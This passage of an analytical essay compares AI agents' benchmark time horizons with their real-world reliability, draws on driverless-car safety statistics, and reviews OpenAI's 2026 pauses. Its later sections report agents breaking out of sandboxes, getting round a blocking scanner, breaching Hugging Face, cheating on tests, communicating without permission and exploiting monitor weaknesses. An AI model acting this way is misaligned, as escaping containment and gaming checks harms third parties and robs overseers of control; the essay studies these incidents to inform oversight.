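$$h = 2.83 \times 2^{-0.160/0.459} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

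If the tasks cluster near one end of their bands, the estimate could range from 1.6 to 3.1 hours. Ord's half-life formula gives 2.5 hours from the shorter band and 3.7 from the longer one. All of these figures are far below the roughly 40 hours that METR's new suite implies for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship that October. That is about 18 times the 2.2-hour estimate.

Much of this gap could arise because the two organisations base their measures on different people's working times. METR's times reflect skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in its small repository check. OpenAI describes its measure only as the time a human would take. If that human is a researcher who already knows the code, 2.2 hours would correspond to between 11 and 40 hours on METR's scale, and the upper figure would close the gap completely. The ratio is very uncertain, but a developer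 who compared the two horizons without converting them could badly misjudge how much agents struggle with real work.

Scoring also differs, since METR's tasks are checked automatically. Witkin quotes METR's list of other differences from real work: no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few tight resource limits and little punishment for mistakes. OpenAI's tasks include any ambiguity a busy researcher leaves in the request. But OpenAI can score only tasks whose outcome it can determine, which probably excludes some of the vaguest work, and researchers are unlikely to delegate tasks they consider hopeless. The true horizon across all research work is therefore probably shorter than two hours.

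### Naam's argument that forecasts are far too high

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam regards this gap as a reason to stop using benchmark trends to forecast what AI can do in practice. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published similar data for a single period. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

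Naam compares these figures with horizons predicted from Epoch AI's capability index. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon has doubled with each gain of about five index points. The predicted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, comes out more than 100 times too high, though its authors have since revised their forecasts.

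The factor of 33 implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours, which METR had not measured for any model. The longest in METR's figures from the spring is 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The factor of 12 probably understates the gap, because Mythos is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October. But METR and *AI 2027* had expected benchmark times to differ from an expert's times, perhaps by as much as a factor of ten. Adjusting for a difference that large would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about 3 and the factor of 12 to just over 1.

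When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that the link between fast-growing capabilities and real-world impact was unclear, and that AI systems couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Naam's criticism applies more to people who use the curve to forecast autonomous work than to METR.

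Naam's second claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is a bigger problem than the first claim for anyone who uses a trend to schedule tests. If real work were only harder by a constant factor, agents would reach each level later but still improve at the same pace.

OpenAI's four published percentages don't settle this. The table shows logistic curves fitted to them, assuming separate slopes for March and October in the top row and a shared slope in the bottom row.

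| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 minutes to 2 h 13 min | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Shared slope | 37 minutes to 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

If the slopes are fitted separately, the 80% horizon hardly moves, as Naam argues, while the 50% horizon grows only a little more slowly than on METR's benchmark. With a shared slope, both horizons grow at the benchmark's pace. The choice between the two fits depends on a small difference in the results, since the separate slopes would have been the same if agents had completed 16% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in March instead of 13%.

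Naam has better evidence at the 80% level than this calculation, because OpenAI also reports on shorter tasks. But June to October is a short period. OpenAI's internal version of the capability index rose by 16.4 points a year, which under Naam's rule implies that the 80% horizon doubles every 3.7 months. Naam's case therefore depends on the absence of roughly one expected doubling, which a change in the tasks people delegated could have hidden.

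Stagnation at 80% reliability is still plausible. METR's benchmark showed something similar for OpenAI's models, whose 80% horizon rose only from 41 to 54 minutes between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Unclear requests and broken tools cause failures on tasks of any length, so they limit the horizon most when the required success rate is high. A developer that requires 80% reliability should take Naam's slow trend seriously, even though the faster trend is a safer guide to when agents might reach a dangerous level.

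In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) made the case more broadly, arguing that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that the essay could do the same. Low success rates for agents working alone give Naam's argument only limited support, because an agent that often needs help can evidently still be very useful to the person helping it. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

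### Work that passes the test and fails the review

METR had found a similar gap in a 2025 randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own repositories. It reported that tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. Their mistake is a good reason to discount staff polls about productivity, including Anthropic's.

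The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and no longer holds. By February 2026, newer data suggested that AI was materially speeding developers up, but METR could no longer say by how much (*Progress Report December - February*, 2026). Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it, which removed the cases with the largest gains. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured their output.

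METR also gave an agent a small set of the trial's real tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. METR later reported the same problem with SWE-bench, where many changes that pass the tests would not be merged into the project. Automatic tests check what a program does, but a maintainer also has to be able to read the code, document it and build on it.

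OpenAI's figures may have this problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human work to correct. It is unclear how many of these mistakes the classifier catches. If reviewers would reject half of the tasks it marks as successful at every task length, the true success rate could never exceed 50%, and the agents would have no meaningful 50% horizon.

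In 2026 METR tried a measure without a pass mark. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human produce the same improvement. If $G_A(x)$ and $G_H(x)$ are the improvements that an agent and a human achieve by spending $x$ dollars, it is the amount $x^*$ at which

$$G_A(x^*) = G_H(x^*)$$

The agent is better value than the human below that budget and worse value above it. The cost includes labour, the agent's running costs and the computing power for experiments.

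METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps since May 2024. METR estimated from two contributors' accounts, and separately with an AI model, that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain.

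The agents started from an already highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run, enough for an improvement of about 4% at the human rate. GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but described most of them as parameter tweaking. Some agents cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

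These results give a developer a reason unrelated to danger to end a run. Once an agent's returns have flattened, hiring a person would produce more than giving the agent more time and money. The $3,300 figure is probably out of date, since METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8. It also comes from one contest in which agents worked alone. METR expects that people who choose well when to use AI could outperform both humans and agents working separately, but its earlier studies sometimes found that people working with AI did worse than people without it.

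### When the gap makes a limit less safe

METR relied partly on this gap when it argued that an agent with a 20-hour horizon could not manage rogue replication. A benchmark horizon works as an upper bound for that purpose only if real performance stays below it. The 2.2-hour and 40-hour horizons are four doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at METR's latest pace. If the gap came mostly from bad instructions and unreliable tools, a company could close part of it in weeks without training a new model. A developer that counts the gap as part of its safety margin therefore has to keep measuring it.

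The average also hides how close agents already come to their benchmark performance on some kinds of work. If every kind of task had the same mix of lengths as OpenAI's two-to-four-hour band, then on the October curve the 79% success rate for monitoring training runs would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 21 hours, and the 25% rate for writing inference code to about half an hour. A threefold difference in success would become a 40-fold difference in horizon. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because OpenAI's monitoring tasks may be shorter. But someone who argues that agents are too unreliable for a dangerous task needs evidence from similar work, because an average dominated by harder tasks would make the danger look more remote than it is. The average would also overstate how reliable agents are at writing inference code.

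The volume of unattended work also matters. Between May and October, agent time per OpenAI researcher rose 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day. The failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% in March to 54% in October. Even if that whole drop came between May and October, each researcher's agents would have had almost eight times as many failures in October as in May, assuming the number of tasks grew in proportion to running time. A limit based only on the success rate would have loosened while people had far more failed work to find.

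A high success rate also doesn't show which tasks need the least supervision. An agent that monitors training runs fails about one time in five, and if it misses a fault overnight, OpenAI may lose a day of expensive computing. An agent that writes inference code fails three times in four, but OpenAI could reasonably let it work alone for longer if it can't deploy its own code.

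## Driverless cars and the removal of the safety driver

Driverless cars have a longer public record of unattended operation than software agents do, because California requires companies to get a permit before running a car with nobody at the wheel and to report crashes. OpenAI, by contrast, decides for itself how long its agents may work alone and which of their failures to publish. The driverless car record includes the results of attempts to judge progress from a fitted trend.

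### Counting takeovers

During road tests, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. California calls each takeover a disengagement. The car may signal for one after detecting a fault, or the driver may step in unprompted. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements and autonomous mileage every year.

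Automotive Fleet reports that Google's cars, now Waymo's, averaged 785 miles between disengagements of one type in late 2014 and 5,318 miles a year later. That is a doubling time of a little over four months, close to recent estimates for AI time horizons. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that US drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. If Google's trend had continued, its disengagements would have been that far apart by spring 2018.

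Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, used an established engineering method instead. A reliability-growth model describes how failures become rarer as engineers find and fix faults. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the expected number of disengagements after $\tau$ miles is

$$\mu(\tau) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + \lambda_0\theta\tau)$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the initial rate per mile and $\theta$ controls how much the rate falls with each failure. The average distance between disengagements is the inverse of this curve's slope:

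$$\frac{1}{\mu'(\tau)} = \frac{1}{\lambda_0} + \theta\tau$$

This distance grows linearly with the miles driven. Once the first term is negligible, doubling the distance requires doubling the total mileage. If the model is right, Google's four-month doubling time could have continued only if its total mileage had also kept doubling every four months.

Merkel fitted the model to the first two-thirds of the monthly data for Waymo and for Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, and compared its forecasts with the remaining third. The model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but both forecasts were broadly consistent with the data. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) applied similar models to four manufacturers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that some of the four showed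 reliability growth. It also fits its own growth trend and cautions that a disengagement is not a crash.

### Why the trend was a poor guide to safety

Reliability-growth models rest on three assumptions that did not hold well in California. They assume that engineers permanently fix the fault behind each failure, that conditions of use stay much the same, so that this year's miles are as difficult as last year's, and that companies keep counting failures in the same way.

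Companies chose where to test, and their reports covered only public roads in California. Merkel notes that Waymo appears to have cut its mileage there in the later part of the data. Suppose a car disengages once per 1,000 miles in the city and once per 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If the company reduces the share of city driving from 80% to 20%, the average distance between disengagements rises from about 1,200 to 4,200 miles with no change to the software. OpenAI's success rates have the same weakness if researchers change which tasks they delegate.

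The companies also had some freedom in what they counted. In its 2016 report to the DMV, Waymo explained that drivers sometimes took over to make the ride more comfortable or help traffic flow, and that the car handed over control in many situations that involved no technical failure. The rules also exempted cars with a deployment permit, which a company needs to carry paying passengers, so the best-proven cars could drop out of the data once they went into service.

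Fixing known faults also doesn't reveal the rare ones that remain. In October 2021, one of Pony.ai's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of small rounding errors shutting down its driving system, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, but a falling rate of ordinary disengagements could not have revealed the error beforehand.

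A company can lower its disengagement rate and still crash far more often than its competitors. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* puts the industry's total at 507,126 miles for the 2017 reporting period. Cruise lowered its disengagement rate in that period. Its cars drove 26% of the miles but were in 21 of the 27 reported crashes, or one crash per 6,300 miles, compared with one per 63,000 for the other companies combined. Cruise may have driven on harder roads, and other drivers may have caused many of the crashes, but a ranking based on progress in disengagements would still have missed the tenfold difference in crash rates.

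In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that better software probably makes safety drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should. The disengagement rate would then fall partly because supervision was getting worse. They also warn that using the rate as a safety measure gives companies an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety. But they think growth models can help a company plan its road tests, provided it checks how accurate earlier forecasts were and corrects for their errors.

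In April 2026 the California DMV stopped requiring disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures that force a test driver to take over, hard braking during tests, and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic.

### How many miles are enough

The alternative to forecasting safety is to demonstrate it. Suppose a car has a constant chance $p$ of a failure in each mile, and the miles are independent. (Ord's half-life model makes a similar assumption about an agent's working time.) The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

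$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step uses $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. Equivalently, $n$ miles without a failure support a failure rate below about $3/n$.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that no known fleet was that large at the time.

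The required mileage is lowest if no deaths occur. It rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. More common outcomes take far fewer miles to test. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under four million injury-free miles would be enough.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Merkel considered it highly unlikely that a company could freeze its software for that long. The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful too, because every car in a fleet runs similar software and can fail for the same reason on the same day. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Millions of uneventful miles with working traffic lights had provided little evidence about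 how the fleet would behave when the lights failed.

### Using earlier evidence without trusting a trend

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything known before the road test. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to use such knowledge. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. When failures are very rare, the starting probabilities largely determine the result, and the assessor can seldom justify them in detail.

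Conservative Bayesian inference therefore asks for only a partial belief. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets an ambitious engineering goal $\epsilon$, perhaps based on simulations or on the verification of a simple backup system that stops the car safely. Of all the starting distributions compatible with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion. For driving without failures, the worst case puts probability $\theta$ on a failure rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest just above the limit $p$ that the company wants to prove. The miles needed for a final confidence $c$ are then approximately

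$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right)$$

Take $p$ as the human fatality rate, $\epsilon$ as a rate 100 times lower, and $c$ as 95%.

| Confidence before road testing | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%. With even odds, the result is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's. The bottom row shows the weakness of the approach, because an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no further evidence from road driving. The method protects against unjustified assumptions about the shape of the starting distribution but not against overconfidence in $\theta$. It still has an advantage over a growth curve, because the assessor has to defend one explicit claim about the current car and doesn't need to assume that past improvement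 will continue.

Software updates raise the further question of how much the old version's record is worth. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work by Strigini on arguing for an improved car's safety from its safe operation before the change. The simplest such argument needs a confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse. If confidence in the old version was $c$, confidence in the new one is at least

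$$c + \varphi - 1$$

If the company has 95% confidence in the old version and 90% confidence in the update, it can have at least 85% confidence in the updated version. The mileage from the old version is still mostly useful as evidence, but each update lowers confidence unless the company collects new evidence.

### From "just around the corner" to Cruise

Expectations in the late 2010s went well beyond what such evidence supported. Waymo launched a commercial taxi service in December 2018, and the following year Zhao and colleagues wrote that practical autonomous vehicles seemed "just around the corner". Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but the wider industry did not follow. The number of companies with a Californian permit to test with a safety driver peaked at 58 and had fallen to 36 by June 2026. Merkel's forecasts of disengagements had been reasonably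 good, but they could not show when a company would be ready to remove the safety driver.

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services separately from the DMV, allowed Cruise to expand to round-the-clock commercial service in San Francisco. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

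On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing that month, after claims that it had shown officials video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permits, and in February 2025 it announced that its robotaxi service would not return.

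The DMV did not need a crash rate to act. One crash is weak evidence of how often such crashes happen, but it can reveal a dangerous behavior, and if a regulator can't trust a company's account, it can't rely on the company's other data. Outsiders still have no reliable crash rate for Cruise. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which identified 50 Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that police would probably have recorded if a human had been driving. But only Waymo had supplied the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

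### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo expanded city by city and reported its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, 14 years after the project began (Waymo, 2023). The total reached 127 million miles by September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and, according to Waymo, 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, the fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months.

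The table compares crash rates per million miles. Waymo's own figures cover all 271.3 million miles in five areas. The IIHS result, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), covers about 50 million miles in four cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
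| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Likely to appear in police records (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own result. Its figures for all police-reportable crashes varied much more, from 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That objection matters more for judging the driving software than for deciding whether the cars should be on the road.

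Waymo has demonstrated a large improvement over human drivers on serious injuries. Its percentages imply about three serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be luck. Deaths alone are still too rare to show an improvement. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed, and there has been at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance, and one or none would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

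These results apply only to the kind of driving Waymo has done. Its comparison covers surface streets, and a good record there did not prepare the cars for freeways, where the company paused service in May 2026 because of problems with construction zones.

Waymo's ridership has also grown more slowly than extrapolation suggested. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 and projected that they would reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. According to Infobae, the figure was a little over 500,000 by September 2026. Weekly rides, which had doubled about every five months before the forecast, then took about 17 months to double again.

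### What the permits require

California's original 2018 rules required a company to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road before charging passengers, but they didn't require a set distance of testing. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) now requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars, first with a safety driver and then without, and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

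These distances are far too short to demonstrate safety. By the $3/n$ rule, even 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below one per 17,000 miles, a limit about 30 times the human rate. The mileage requirement can screen out cars that are plainly not ready. For the rest, the DMV relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough for its intended use. Companies have to describe how their evidence supports the argument, but they don't have to submit all the evidence.

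The DMV also has better tools once cars are in service. It can restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or weather conditions, or require a safety driver again. A regulator with these options can act on weaker evidence, because a mistaken restriction harms the company much less than losing its permit would. Neither these rules nor the action against Cruise required anyone to extrapolate a trend.

### From cars to software agents

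The $3/n$ rule applies to software agents too. Showing that an agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1% of runs requires about 300 runs without one, which is also how many tasks METR thinks it would need at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires three million such runs. A company whose agents complete 100,000 comparable runs a day could collect that many in a month.

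An AI agent's record soon covers a model that nobody uses any more. OpenAI released four new models between December 2025 and April 2026. If a developer is 95% confident in its original model and 95% confident that each replacement is no worse than the last, that guarantees only 75% confidence in the fourth replacement. The 95% for each replacement may be too high, since a more capable agent can do harm that its predecessor couldn't, and people tend to give it longer and less familiar tasks. Waymo's software changes too, but its cars have been doing much the same job for years.

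Agents' failures are also harder to count than car crashes. A crash leaves damage, and the law requires the company to report it. But when the agent in the simulated software company renamed a chat account, nothing stopped working. A low number of recorded incidents may therefore mean only that nobody noticed the others. Developers would need to log harmful actions as well as the number of runs, or outsiders would face the same problem they have with Cruise.

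Evidence can build up more easily for parts of the system that stay in place when the model changes. A permission check that blocks deletions can stay the same through several generations of models, like the simple backup system that stops a car. Its record is useful, but Zhao and colleagues warn that how well a car's backup works depends on the situations the main system puts it in. The same is true of the permission check, because a new model may get around it by methods earlier models never used.

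## OpenAI's 2026 pauses after agents exceeded their instructions

California's regulators stopped Cruise after one crash, without waiting for a reliable crash rate. OpenAI relied on similar evidence in 2026, when it paused or held back its models four times, mainly because their agents had acted without permission. In its published explanations, OpenAI does not base any of these decisions on a fitted trend.

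### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause. OpenAI had built a model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company then allowed limited internal use under monitoring. When the model reached the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment that restricts what an agent can affect, it often looked for a way out. Earlier models had stopped at those limits and gone back to the user.

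In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest that METR also used. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part. In another case, the model got around a scanner that had blocked it from copying other systems' private solutions, and told the user what it was doing.

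OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention since.

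The replay was a weak test because it used failures OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't always repeat them. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. Still, the replay probably provided enough evidence to restore access that was limited, monitored and easy to withdraw.

Capping each run at less than an hour would have prevented the GitHub post, but also the long research work OpenAI built the model to do. Basing the cap on the model's time horizon would have allowed longer runs as the model improved, giving it more time to find a way out.

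### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do.

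The agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answers by cheating, and continuing could not improve their scores. Many carried on because they had wrongly inferred that the scoring also checked how they found the answers.

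Much of the trouble came from tasks the agents couldn't do. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. In a time-horizon estimate, such tasks would count only as failures.

OpenAI first paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It resumed other work project by project as each met new security requirements. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more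 evidence of alignment, meaning the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight.

OpenAI's reasons for the August pause also included early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. Neither rule clearly covered the research model behind the attack, since OpenAI did not plan to release it and had not yet rated any model "Critical" for cyber.

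METR's time horizon would not have triggered a pause either. Sol's agents played a smaller part in the July attack. METR's cautious estimate of Sol's horizon in late June was 11.3 hours, well below its earlier 20-hour bound. The amount of cheating METR found was a better warning than the horizon.

OpenAI had more direct warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. After the attack, OpenAI found that agents had probed forbidden systems and communicated without permission more and more often over a training run that contributed to the research model. That trend would have justified a limit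 if OpenAI had measured it earlier.

METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed in May and June.

The new rules require monitoring whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system flags a concern, as long as the earlier model took to find a weakness in its sandbox. OpenAI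 says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

This one-hour response time is the closest thing to a limit in hours in OpenAI's published rules. It depends on how quickly people can react, so a longer time horizon is no reason to extend it. If anything, that is a reason to shorten the response time, because a more capable agent can do more damage in an hour.

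Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could see the same public capability trends, so their disagreement was about the safeguards.

### Eleven days in September

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and explained the decision on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

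During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws. It then said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

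That is a fairly low standard, because it allows for escapes that are difficult, or that the monitors detect but people stop too late. It also provides evidence only about containment, not about whether the agents had become less inclined to escape.

The standard also relies on the monitors, and their reliability was in doubt. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

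OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the rules that followed. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access during training. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

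OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September, while training was still paused, news reports said the company had dropped the plan. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests that found problems with safety, alignment and staying within authorised tasks. In its November post, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back. The only reason it gave for such decisions was that it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

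OpenAI has been more specific about training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, like the one California's DMV expects for a driverless car. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also recommend thresholds that block further work if models recognise too often that they are being tested. But the guidelines don't cover internal use or release, so they don't establish what OpenAI would have to show about GPT-6.1 before customers could use it.

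The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done very well on a test of this behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began giving models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra with restrictions, even though it was more capable than Sol, then held back the next version because of how that version behaved.

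GPT-6.1 may have been more likely than GPT-6 to exceed its instructions, or the test may have missed similar behavior in GPT-6. The published results are not enough to tell which. The test was modelled on a known incident, and by the $3/n$ rule, even 100 runs without a violation would rule out only violation rates above about 3%. By 1 December, AISI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so holding back GPT-6.1 had not stopped work on the series.

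### What an agent can do and what it tries to do

An agent causes this kind of harm only if it tries something it has no permission to do and succeeds. If $d$ is the chance that it tries during a run, and $s$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, then

$$P(\text{successful overreach}) = d \cdot s$$

Capability tests mainly provide evidence about $s$, but OpenAI imposed its limits largely because of evidence about $d$, the agent's disposition to exceed its instructions. METR had explicitly excluded alignment from its November 2025 forecast, so the forecast could not have predicted $d$ even if it had still applied.

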